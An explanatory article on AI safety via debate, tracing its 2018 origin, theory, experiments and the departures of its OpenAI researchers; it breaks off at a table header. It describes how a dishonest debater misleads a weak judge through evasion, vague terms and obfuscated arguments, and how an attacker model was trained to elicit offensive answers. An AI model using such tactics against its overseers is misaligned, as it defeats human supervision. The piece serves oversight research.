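# The dispersal of OpenAI's early alignment researchers and what became of AI safety via debate

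## What AI safety via debate is, and when its researchers left OpenAI

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems. Two systems argue against each other, a judge decides which one won, and the verdict sets the reward that both train on. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. Researchers consider it a form of scalable oversight, which aims to supervise AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot reliably check unaided.

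All three authors later left OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving went to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and then to the UK government. Paul Christiano founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Their dispersal might explain what became of debate, because it may have left the method without an organization that could use it in production training, the training that produces the models a company releases to users. Whether this explanation is right depends partly on what debate requires of a company that adopts it and partly on when each researcher left.

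### The problem behind the proposal

By 2018 OpenAI already had a way to train systems on goals that nobody could write down as a formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs and choose the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and the system then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. TIME counts Christiano among the technique's principal architects. A later variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), works the same way except that a model supplies the judgments.

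RLHF works only when a person can tell a good output from a bad one. Irving and colleagues order tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate the easiest tasks, such as picking up a block. A person can't steer a strangely built robot through a backflip, but can recognize a good one. In still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so someone else has to point it out. That criticism may itself be wrong and need a reply, which may also be wrong. In debate, this exchange continues until the judge has enough information to decide.

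Christiano had already proposed another approach, iterated amplification. A model answers a hard question. The human supervisor then breaks the question into easier subquestions, asks the model those too, and uses the replies to score the original answer. The model trains on those scores and becomes a better assistant for the next round, so the supervisor can take on larger questions. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving called debate a version of amplification. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) similarly compares debate to "factored cognition", in which a human splits a task into manageable pieces, much as a debate eventually narrows to a claim that is easy to verify.

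In basic amplification the human picks which piece to examine by asking the subquestions, but in debate an opponent picks it. The opponent may be much smarter than the human and has every reason to find the weak spot. In the talk slides *Safety at OpenAI*, Irving (2019) concluded that this makes a short debate more powerful than an equally shallow amplification, while amplification in its purest form stays closer to what a human would do.

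### How the game works

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each of them states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. Each debater trains to raise its chance of winning. One side's gain is the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum.

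The debaters learn through self-play, the method DeepMind's AlphaZero used to master Go. Each side always faces an opponent of about its own strength, so the task gets harder as the players improve.

The paper's running example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. A judge who stopped there would side with Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

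The full case for an answer is a tree of all possible points and counterpoints, far too big for a human to read, and a debate follows a single path down it. This exchange, for example, doesn't cover every consideration about beaches and February weather. The judge can learn something about the whole tree from a single path only because two strong players chose it, each steering towards the other's weakest point. This works only if the rules are harsh. If Alice changes her answer to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, even though changing her mind would count in her favour in a human conversation.

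Once training is over the model can simply answer. The debates belong to the training, and users need never see one.

### The central bet

"AI safety via debate" rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, every lie gives the opponent a winning reply, and a debater that trains for long enough should learn that honesty is the better strategy. The paper adds three hopes: that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they can; that ordinary training methods would find something close to that equilibrium; and that the resulting agents would be about as capable as agents trained with no safety measures. The paper acknowledges that its central claim is an empirical question that has to be settled separately for each setting.

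The idea had some informal support. The researchers built a website where two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge sees nothing, and each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge. Suppose the picture shows a cat. Alice says that the middle of a certain small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to lie, says that the picture shows a dog in a field and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. Bob has to keep inventing facts that fit his earlier ones, and when he runs out, Alice reveals her pixel at the spot they disagree about. "AI safety via debate" reports that lying was extremely difficult among players who knew the game, though the researchers ran no formal test.

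The cat-versus-dog debate is an easy case because it ends in a single pixel that nobody can fake. The paper lists harder ones. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be hard to beat. A debate about a proof thousands of pages long may narrow to one inference that relies on concepts the judge doesn't know. In the 2019 slides, Irving suspected there was a threshold, so that with a weak judge "debate gets nowhere or ends in disaster", while with a strong enough judge it can align systems far more capable than the judge. He thought humans were somewhere near the threshold, but called the whole idea mostly an educated guess.

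The slides also describe a worse problem, using black swans as an example. Alice says there are no black swans, since otherwise Bob would find one. Bob says he can't find one, but they might still exist. Alice tells the judge to trust her that Bob is smart enough to find one. Who should win depends on how good Bob is at finding swans, which the judge can't determine from the arguments. Even when a refutation exists, the debater who needs it may be unable to find it. Irving listed several partial fixes. OpenAI's experiments with human debaters later got stuck on a closely related problem.

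### What a weak judge can do in theory

The paper's theorem concerns which problems a limited judge could answer if the debaters played perfectly. It comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The theorem replaces the human judge with a computer program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can answer the problems in the class P. If an agent proposes a solution *x* and the judge only checks it, the judge can answer the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found. *AI safety via debate* likens this second case to ordinary reinforcement learning with a single agent.

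Now let an opponent answer back. Alice wins on question *q* if she has some move *x* such that, whatever reply *y* Bob makes, the judge still says yes:

∃*x* ∀*y*. *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Each further turn adds another "there is a move" or "for every reply" to the chain and takes the debate one level up the polynomial hierarchy, an ordered series of problem classes. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written as such a chain, and each turn of the debate corresponds to one step in it.

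One example in the paper is counting the primes below a million. The obvious way is to check the numbers one by one. In a debate, Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and Bob picks again. After about twenty rounds they disagree about one number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime and do some addition and subtraction.

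Bob must always know which half is false. The theorem assumes this optimal play, and without it the black swan problem arises. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem does refute the pessimistic intuition that a supervisor can never get reliable answers to questions far harder than those it can check directly.

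### The experiment with digits

"AI safety via debate" reports a test with machines on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. It was trained on random selections of nonzero pixels and then frozen. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% of the time from four.

Two debaters see the whole digit. One argues for the true label and the other for a false one, and they take turns revealing a pixel to the judge. Neither can misreport a pixel, so the debater arguing for the false label can mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to reveal. After four or six pixels in total, the debater whose label the judge rates as more likely wins.

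When the liar had to commit to its false digit before the first move, the honest player won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. This version used nine games per image, one for each wrong digit, and the honest player had to win all nine to win the image. When the liar didn't have to commit and could win through any mistake by the judge, the honest player's rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 68.4% of the time when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first.

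These results are good, but they support a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. The debaters were played by an untrained search program that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge's network, so it stood in for nearly perfect players. The experiment shows that honesty has the advantage in this game when both sides play very well. It doesn't show whether training would ever produce such players, or whether the advantage would hold when the judge is a person and the moves are sentences.

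Language was the goal from the start, but *AI safety via debate* used images because the dialogue systems of 2018 were so poor. In the podcast episode *16 - Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), Irving said that he, Christiano and Amodei had moved into language models because the safety algorithms they wanted to test involved humans and machines talking problems through.

### What production training would require

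A company will use a method in production training if the method yields a usable reward signal, the company has the infrastructure and staff to run it, and it works better than what the company already does. In theory, debate meets the first condition, because the judge's verdict serves as the reward. Since human time is expensive, "AI safety via debate" proposes training a model on human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates, just as a reward model replaces human raters in RLHF.

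Debate's infrastructure is harder to build than RLHF's. In RLHF, a reward model scores a system's output. Debate requires two debaters, a multi-turn exchange and a judge for every question, and the debaters must be able to sustain an argument. In 2019, Irving planned to start small. He told the Future of Life Institute that even a question, an answer and a single counterargument should, at least in theory, beat asking for the answer alone on some tasks.

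Debate also had unusual staffing needs. If the method depends on how well people judge arguments, someone has to study how they do it. According to Irving's slides, OpenAI was trying to hire social scientists for this work.

Debate was weakest on the last consideration, its advantage over existing methods. Irving and colleagues wanted safe methods that could compete with unsafe ones. In the slides, too, "fancy alignment algorithms" have to keep up with normal machine learning. But debate's promised advantage grows as systems become more capable than the people judging them. While a person can still judge an answer by reading it, RLHF works with less machinery. For a company in 2018, most of debate's benefit therefore lay in the future, regardless of which researchers it employed.

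### Who worked on debate, and when they left

Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led OpenAI's Reflection Team. His 2019 slides show it as one of four safety subteams, the one that tried to learn what people want by asking them questions. Two colleagues who did not co-write the 2018 paper also contributed directly to the debate agenda. Irving notes that Amanda Askell co-wrote his article *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which ML Anthology's *Irving, Geoffrey* lists under the journal Distill in 2019. Beth Barnes ran the human debate experiments, and Irving says he hired her to do so. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic credited the 2018 paper's three authors first and then related work by Irving, Askell, Barnes and Evan Hubinger.

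Four other researchers who come up in discussions of the dispersal have a looser link to debate. William Saunders, Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 paper on model-written critiques, which developed from the idea of debate. Daniel Ziegler worked on RLHF for language models.

| Person | Role in debate | Left OpenAI | Next employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Lead author | After 24 April 2019, probably before 2020; month unconfirmed | DeepMind |
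| Dario Amodei | Author | December 2020 (announcement) | Anthropic, as co-founder |
| Paul Christiano | Author | Early 2021, before 27 April | ARC, as founder |
| Amanda Askell | Collaborator on the study of human judges | February 2021, going by LinkedIn | Anthropic |
| Beth Barnes | Ran the human debate experiments | Unconfirmed | ARC, in the evaluations project that became METR |
| William Saunders | Later work on critiques | Between about November 2023 and May 2024 | Unconfirmed |
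| Jeff Wu | Later work on critiques | 2022 or later; month unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Long Ouyang | Later work on critiques | 2022 or later; month unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Daniel Ziegler | RLHF colleague | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Amodei's departure date is the firmest. OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that he was leaving, and added that staff had heard the news earlier that month. He was vice president of research, and the announcement credits him with work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, so debate was a small part of what he did there. He may also have thought debate less necessary than his co-authors did. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he and Amodei had disagreed in 2018 or 2019 about how models would behave as they scaled up. As Irving remembers it, Amodei thought a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well. Irving expected a break somewhere around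 human level, past which none of the earlier evidence would apply. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that debate's co-authors never agreed on how much the method was needed.

Christiano left soon after. In *Announcing the alignment research center*, Christiano (2021) wrote on 27 April that he was now working at the center full-time, and the OpenAI Foundation gives his years at the company as 2017 to 2021. He told TIME that his main reason for leaving was wanting to return to theoretical research. On the timing, he said that several of his collaborators had just left to found Anthropic, which "somewhat increased" his incentive to work with people outside OpenAI.

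Irving, the debate paper's lead author, almost certainly left OpenAI before the 2020–2021 wave of departures began. He was still giving talks on safety at OpenAI on 24 April 2019. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post about the agreements that departing staff signed, he wrote that he left "prior to my cliff" and never had any vested equity. A cliff is the date on which the first portion of an employee's equity becomes theirs, usually a year after the grant. Irving was already at OpenAI when the debate paper came out in May 2018. If he had left with Amodei in December 2020, he would have worked there for more than two and a half years without reaching a cliff, which is very hard to believe. An exit in 2019 fits much better, though he could have left in the first months of 2020 if he received his grant well after he arrived.

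Most of the people who left in that wave had not worked on debate. Commenters on *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a forum thread from the time, list Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Ben Mann, Daniela Amodei and Nicholas Joseph among those leaving, none of them an author of the 2018 paper. Askell's departure date, February 2021, also comes from a commenter on the thread, who was reading LinkedIn profiles, so it is only a decent guess. Of the people who worked directly on debate, Dario Amodei and Askell left with the group that founded Anthropic.

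Saunders, Wu and Ouyang were all still publishing from OpenAI in 2022. Saunders appears on a list of safety researchers who had left in the previous six months, reprinted by thezvi in *OpenAI*, a blog post on the resignations of May 2024. The alignment team continued after Christiano left. In the forum thread announcing his departure, someone replied that Jan Leike had just joined OpenAI to lead the team.

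## OpenAI's human debate experiments and the problem they left unsolved

The language models of 2018 were too weak to debate, so Irving and Askell proposed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) to test the method without machine learning, with two people debating and a third judging. They argued that the human judges would stay the same even as algorithms changed over the years.

Each experiment would test whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. This is hard to measure because most people have little practice at building a long, consistent lie. The honest side might win because its opponent lies badly, and a trained model may lie better. The experimenters therefore have to find or train good liars before they can learn anything about the judges. Irving and Askell worried mainly that a positive result would be falsely reassuring. They thought a negative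 result would be easier to believe, since they expected alignment to get harder as systems improve.

Choosing a task is also difficult. The experimenters must know the right answer, the judge must not, and a wrong answer must be plausible. The full case for the right answer must be too long to fit into the debate, because otherwise one debater could write it out. The judge also needs something to check, so a debate about a coin flip that only the debaters saw is useless. The cat-versus-dog game meets most of these conditions, but a judge can spoil it by asking each player to spend 15 seconds naming details of the picture, because the honest player can read them off while the liar has to invent them quickly.

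Irving, Askell and others at OpenAI also tried a few debates between experts on theoretical computer science. In one, even the layperson who sat in on the debate picked the liar because they had misunderstood the question, which the honest debater never noticed. In the next, on how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout, and all the judges picked the honest debater. Irving and Askell did not count either debate as data, but they concluded that the rules of a debate matter a great deal.

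### Physics puzzles and evasive liars

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes what the team did next, in the second half of 2019. The main researchers were Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a good grasp of concepts but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same.) In each debate, one debater who understood the puzzle defended the right answer, another defended a worse one, and the judge had to decide which was right.

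At first the team planned a conventional study. Debaters would write free text, up to 350 characters at a time, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, would read the transcripts. The team would compare the workers' accuracy with their unaided guesses and with their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might be right or wrong. (The second comparison is close to what later researchers call consultancy, where one side argues and nobody opposes it.)

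The team dropped this plan. Mechanical Turk workers rushed, but even very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour and could question the debaters did not reliably reach the right answer.

Barnes and colleagues then wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, and participants to feel that the liar was at a real disadvantage. The researchers ran debates mostly among themselves, worked out how the liar was winning, changed the rules and tried again. They didn't publish the number of debates or a measured success rate, so the 90% is only a target. Their results are a list of ways to cheat and rules meant to prevent them.

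The first problem was evasion. When asked an awkward question, the dishonest debater would pretend not to understand, or would ask a new question to change the subject. The team responded by breaking the debate into rounds. In each round, both sides make two to four short claims at the same time, within a limit of 250 characters, and then object to each other's claims. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate on the last and narrowest disagreement. This applies the idea behind the 2018 paper's prime-counting debate to arguments in words. To make the test stricter, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

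### Ambiguity and cross-examination

The tighter format also made vague phrases more useful to a liar, who could decide later what they meant. Honest debaters couldn't easily avoid such phrases either, because it's very hard to refer exactly to an unfamiliar concept in 250 characters.

Barnes and colleagues give an example from a question about an iceberg in a tub. The dishonest debater says that when the air inside the iceberg escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so the water spills over. If the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg pushes aside more water, the dishonest debater says that "the iceberg" meant only the ice, which does push aside more. If the honest debater instead attacks the step from there to the spill, the dishonest debater says that "the iceberg" meant the ice and the air together, which would raise the water if they pushed more of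 it aside. Neither meaning supports both steps, but the final round covers only one step.

Their remedy was cross-examination. The system saves a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, for instance whether "the iceberg" includes the air, and show the reply to the judge. The copy has no information about which step is under attack, so it can't pick the meaning that best defends that step. The honest debater can ask the same question several times. If the answers conflict, it shows the judge the contradiction, and if they agree, it attacks whichever step the answer makes false.

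Barnes told Filan in an April 2021 podcast interview that she had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many for this to work. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested questioning an earlier version of the debater instead.

People can't be copied, so the human debates needed substitutes for a saved copy of a debater. One was to replay the debate from the disputed statement whenever an answer surprised the opponent. Another was to question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

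The team found that, with perfect players, cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be far too long for the judge to read. They thought it also helped in practice.

The project was still growing in August 2020. Barnes advertised for people who knew physics well and were good at deception to play the dishonest side, and offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters. The team was again using paid online workers as judges, screened for ability and given five minutes for the final round. If the protocol held up, the team would probably bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

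By the end of the year the rules had become elaborate. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, posted on 23 December 2020, list these repairs among others:

| What the dishonest debater could do | The new rule |
|---|---|
| Make only true claims that together suggest something false | Each round also asks which answer the claims support, and debaters can pursue that question |
| Keep returning to the same point to force a draw | Choosing where the debate goes next costs a small part of the debater's score |
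| Claim 99.99% certainty where the honest figure is 98%, and win 98% of the time | Debaters train on a score that punishes confident mistakes, instead of on wins |
| Quibble over whether a claim is strictly "true" | Debaters argue over which of two answers is better |

The penalty for steering the debate is well designed. An honest debater who has spotted a mistake is penalised for moving towards it but recovers the loss on reaching it, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps being penalised because there is no mistake to find. But like most of the other rules, this one works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is.

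### Arguments that nobody can refute

In the 2019 debates, Barnes had already come across an argument that she was pretty sure was wrong but whose flaw she couldn't find. She was playing both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. As the honest debater, she was confident that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe squirted farther.

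A year later Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, a debater could build such an argument, which they called an obfuscated argument, for every physics question they had been studying. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument is too long to search and neither knows which few steps are false. Irving's black swan example had already raised the general worry. The new finding was that a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language, in a way that is hard to tell from honest debate.

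Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A mathematical test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. The liar claims that it has no prime factors below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims is wrong, but if an honest debater could always tell which one, they could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat debate, because the proof behind the honest answer is visibly simpler.

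Their recipe from formal logic shows how general the trick is. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Together these would prove F, so one of them must be false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The liar then defends each of the two in the same way, using new statements that are also fifty-fifty. This gives four claims, exactly one of them false, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims with still only one false.

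In a physics debate, the liar uses a looser method, repeatedly picking sub-claims that sound like something an honest debater would say. Each one is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it's wrong. Some of the sub-claims will turn out to be false, and a false claim that the opponent has let pass is very useful for defending a false answer.

### A hundred steps with one mistake

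Suppose a liar defends a wrong answer with an argument of 100 steps. The conclusion depends on every step, and exactly one is false. The honest debater knows from a separate line of reasoning that the answer is wrong, but each step looks 99% likely to be true. The rules require the honest debater to attack a particular step, so they can only guess. In 99% of debates they guess wrong, and the judge finds nothing wrong with the step and rules for the liar. A model trained on those verdicts would learn to argue as the liar did.

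The judge could become more suspicious of long arguments. If 100 independent steps each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Perhaps a judge should reject such arguments.

Honest arguments on hard questions are long as well. If the honest debater defends a right answer in 100 true steps, this time the dishonest debater can claim that there is a mistake somewhere but it's impossible to find. A judge who is 99% sure of each step is again only 37% sure of the whole argument, and under the suspicious rule must reject the right answer. Barnes and Christiano sketched parts of two honest arguments for comparison. Each already had at least 20 claims with less than half the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably too much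 to expect of a judge.

The judge could tell the two arguments apart only by checking steps at random, where each check has a 1% chance of finding a mistake in the dishonest argument and no chance of finding one in the honest argument. For a 95% chance of catching the liar, the judge has to check 95 of the 100 steps. If there's enough computing power for that, a debate is unnecessary, because both sides can write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate a human checker can go through them line by line.

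Some long arguments are safer because they don't depend on every step. If a conclusion fails only when at least 20 of an argument's 100 steps are false, ten random checks have about a 90% chance of finding a false step when the conclusion is wrong. Debate can still work for arguments that are robust or short relative to the computing power available in training. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither.

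This also undoes most of the theoretical promise. The results about PSPACE and NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computing power. With realistic debaters, according to Barnes and Christiano, the guarantee shrinks to the class MA, in which a judge who may flip coins checks a proof of manageable length. MA is close to NP, the level at which the 2018 paper placed a single agent with no opponent.

A reader of the post suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the argument is of this suspicious kind. That might sometimes work, but an expert's suspicion often comes from having solved many similar problems, which is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check. Barnes told Filan that she might find a mechanics argument fishy because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Most judges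 would have the same difficulty with most questions.

The experimental evidence is thin. Barnes said in the same interview that the team had come up with a number of obfuscated arguments and "eyeballed them", and that she didn't think other people should necessarily be convinced. She wanted someone to test properly whether people can tell such arguments from honest ones. She also warned that it shouldn't reassure anyone if human debaters turned out to be bad at producing them, since models trained to win debates would get plenty of practice. But the logical recipe for these arguments doesn't depend on any experiment, and a capable debater would probably discover something like it.

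### The same problem in amplification

Iterated amplification has the same problem, even though it involves no dishonest debater. If the supervisor breaks a question into 100 subquestions and the model can't answer one of them correctly, the supervisor combines 99 right answers with a wrong one and gets a wrong result. According to a reply under Barnes and Christiano's post, people can't always tell this way of breaking down the question from a good one without unpacking the entire tree of questions.

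Barnes and Christiano therefore looked for something to add to both methods. They thought debate checks knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning. But models also learn rules of thumb from data, and the honest justification for those is that they have worked on every example so far. A debater can't prove that to a judge without going back through the training data.

Christiano's idea for this was "learning the prior", later called imitative generalization. Barnes explained it to Filan with dog breeds. If every husky in the training pictures stands on snow, a neural network may learn that snow means husky. Researchers instead search for written instructions that let people who know nothing about breeds label the training pictures correctly. They also ask those people how plausible the instructions are, which favors instructions about grey fur and pointed ears over instructions about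 snow. People then use the best instructions to label new pictures, and a model learns to imitate their labels. Instructions covering everything a large model knows would be impossibly long, and Barnes didn't think anyone yet had a version of the method that would work.

In the December post, Barnes and Christiano wrote that theory or machine learning experiments would probably suit this question better than experiments with people, which implies that the human debates had served their purpose.

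### Who was still there

Irving took part in the work of late 2019, so he can't have left OpenAI before July of that year. The December 2020 post lists him only among the people thanked for feedback and doesn't mention Ouyang. By then the researchers were Barnes and Christiano, with substantial help from William Saunders, who had built the web interface for the debates. Six days after they published, OpenAI announced that Amodei was leaving. Christiano left in early 2021. Barnes was still at OpenAI when she spoke to Filan that April, but she no longer worked on debate.

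The team therefore got stuck after Irving left but before most of the others left. In December, Barnes and Christiano indicated that the wider research was changing direction but gave no sign that it was ending. Looking back in April, Barnes said the team had become convinced enough of the limitation "to move on to some other things". This is decent evidence that the human experiments stopped because of their results, but it isn't conclusive, because Christiano was one of only two main researchers remaining and he left within about four months.

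Another remark in the interview fits the dispersal explanation better. Barnes told Filan that she mostly didn't expect anyone to train AI systems with debate itself, and she thought Christiano didn't either. They studied it as a convenient stand-in for amplification. Acting out an amplification tree with 30 questions takes 30 people who can't see each other's work, while a debate takes three. She thought Irving was more inclined to believe the eventual method would look like debate. If she was right, the person at OpenAI with the most faith in debate as a training method had left before researchers found its most serious problem.

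Irving kept working on it, and his later team at the UK AI Security Institute proposed a variant called prover-estimator debate to address obfuscated arguments. "We don't have a good solution to this problem," he told 80,000 Hours in 2026. He said it could affect any scalable oversight method once models become too capable for humans to supervise reliably, including amplification and constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of having a model judge outputs against written principles.

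## Google DeepMind: Geoffrey Irving's team and the later training experiments

At DeepMind, Irving led the Scalable Alignment team and worked with the company's large language models, Gopher and its stronger successor Chinchilla. Debate now had one of its authors inside a company with frontier models, yet Filan began AXRP's 2022 interview, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, by asking what had happened to debate. Irving answered that he was still doing it and was "building up towards it" through smaller projects.

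### The parts of a debate

Ethan Perez led one of these projects, in which one language model, the attacker, wrote questions meant to make another, the target, say something offensive or false. At first the researchers gave the attacker only a few example questions, or the opening of a numbered list, and let it continue. They put up to a million of its questions to the target and used a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to pick out the bad answers. Then they trained the attacker on its successes, partly with reinforcement learning. False alarms from the classifier were acceptable because a person would look at what it flagged.

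Irving told AXRP that this "red teaming" was a very primitive first example of debate's self-play. The attacker and the target were both Gopher, so they were equally capable, as two debaters should be. But only the attacker was trained, and the target couldn't dispute the classifier's verdict.

Another project, GopherCite, dealt with the end of a debate, where the judge needs something to check. The judge checks a pixel in the cat-versus-dog game. A debate about the world could end with a fact that everyone knows, but there are few of those. GopherCite runs a Google search, reads a page, and gives a short answer with a word-for-word quote from the page. People judge whether the quote supports the answer, and their judgments supply the training reward. Irving wanted debaters to be able to use such quotes as evidence.

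By Irving's account, human raters accepted 80% of GopherCite's answers on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, and 67% on part of ELI5, a set of questions that ask for explanations. The ELI5 figure also rose to 80% when the model skipped the third of questions on which the reward model scored its answers lowest. The raters judged whether an answer was plausible and supported, and a false answer can be both. He thought such answers were rare but had no figure for them.

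Filan objected that GopherCite's training rewards a model for finding convincing evidence for whatever it has already said. Irving replied that one quote was never meant to be enough. The plan was a debate in which a model could give several quotes and an opponent could respond with others, but GopherCite did not include an opponent.

Irving also worked with Adam Gleave on reducing the cost of human judgments. They wanted to measure the reward model's uncertainty so that researchers could ask people only the questions whose answers would improve it. Researchers usually do this by training several copies of a model and measuring how much their predictions differ. For Chinchilla, retraining a fifth of the 70 billion parameters in each of ten copies takes 280 gigabytes of memory. Gleave and Irving tried versions that needed less memory on smaller models, but these couldn't distinguish questions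 that more data would settle from questions on which people's answers split almost evenly. Irving called the paper a partial negative result.

Sparrow, another DeepMind project of about 2022, has a weaker connection to debate. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the team had trained the model mostly to answer factual questions, and that it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After the team also trained it on poetry, it still behaved well on factual questions but readily wrote horrible racist poems. Irving gave this as one reason why he trusts generalization less than many people at AI companies do. It helps to explain why he disagreed with Amodei about whether well-trained models would stay well behaved.

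### What was still missing in 2022

Irving told AXRP that he still hadn't implemented the full system. The team had tried "bits and pieces" of debate that it hadn't shared, but it hadn't run long debates with many rounds. He was confident that future models would critique themselves in some way, and much less sure about the rest of the scheme.

In the 2018 paper, the judge listens in silence until the end of the debate. Irving had come to think this was obviously wrong, because people need to ask questions and say what they think so far. He hoped that training would produce these exchanges without a special rule. If Alice has argued honestly and thinks she should win, but isn't certain that the judge has followed her, she can ask the judge while there is still time to clear up any misunderstanding. A debater trained to win should therefore learn to check.

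Filan worried that debaters might pester the judge constantly, since asking carries no penalty, and that a debater who knows more about the judge can manipulate them better. Irving thought the benefits clearly outweighed this. He wouldn't feel very safe if people's only protection was that a malicious debater understood them badly. He wanted rules under which honesty wins even when the debaters know the judge well.

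It's hard to say why the team never trained debaters. One likely reason is that models weren't good enough at debating. As late as 2026, Irving told 80,000 Hours that models could sustain only a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning before their accuracy decayed and the exchange broke down, while people can debate for hours. Working with human raters was also slow, because they needed long instructions and repeated correction. Irving was trying to hire cognitive scientists for this, much as he had looked for social scientists at OpenAI. He later left to work for the UK government.

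Weak models would have delayed debate training at any company, whoever worked there. But DeepMind's eventual positive result came from a debate with one answer and one critique, close to the starting point Irving had proposed in 2019. The team may not have needed long debates to begin training, although a model of Gopher's generation might have written critiques too poor to be useful.

### Testing debate without training

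In July 2024, DeepMind published a large study of debate, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024). Irving was not one of its eleven authors. Jonah Brown-Cohen, who had led a theoretical paper on "doubly-efficient debate" the year before, was a co-author. The researchers tested whether two strong language models can help a weaker one reach the right answer by debating in front of it. The weaker model stood in for a human judge, which made it practical to run the experiment at scale, with nine tasks, 128 questions from each and about five million model calls. The team presented the work at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

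Every question had two possible answers. In three of the tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, and a tool confirmed that the quotes were real. In five others, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge could see everything the debaters saw, so the debaters' only advantage was ability. The last task combined text with images.

Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters, each assigned an answer to defend. In each of three rounds, the debaters wrote their arguments at the same time. For each turn, the model wrote four drafts and chose the most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5.

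Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues admit that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Comparing debate with a judge who answers alone is more informative.

When the judge couldn't see the article, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. This is hardly surprising, since the debaters were the judge's only source of information. Simply giving the judge the article worked better still. On the five tasks with nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge:

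| Judge | Strength compared with the debaters | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|---|
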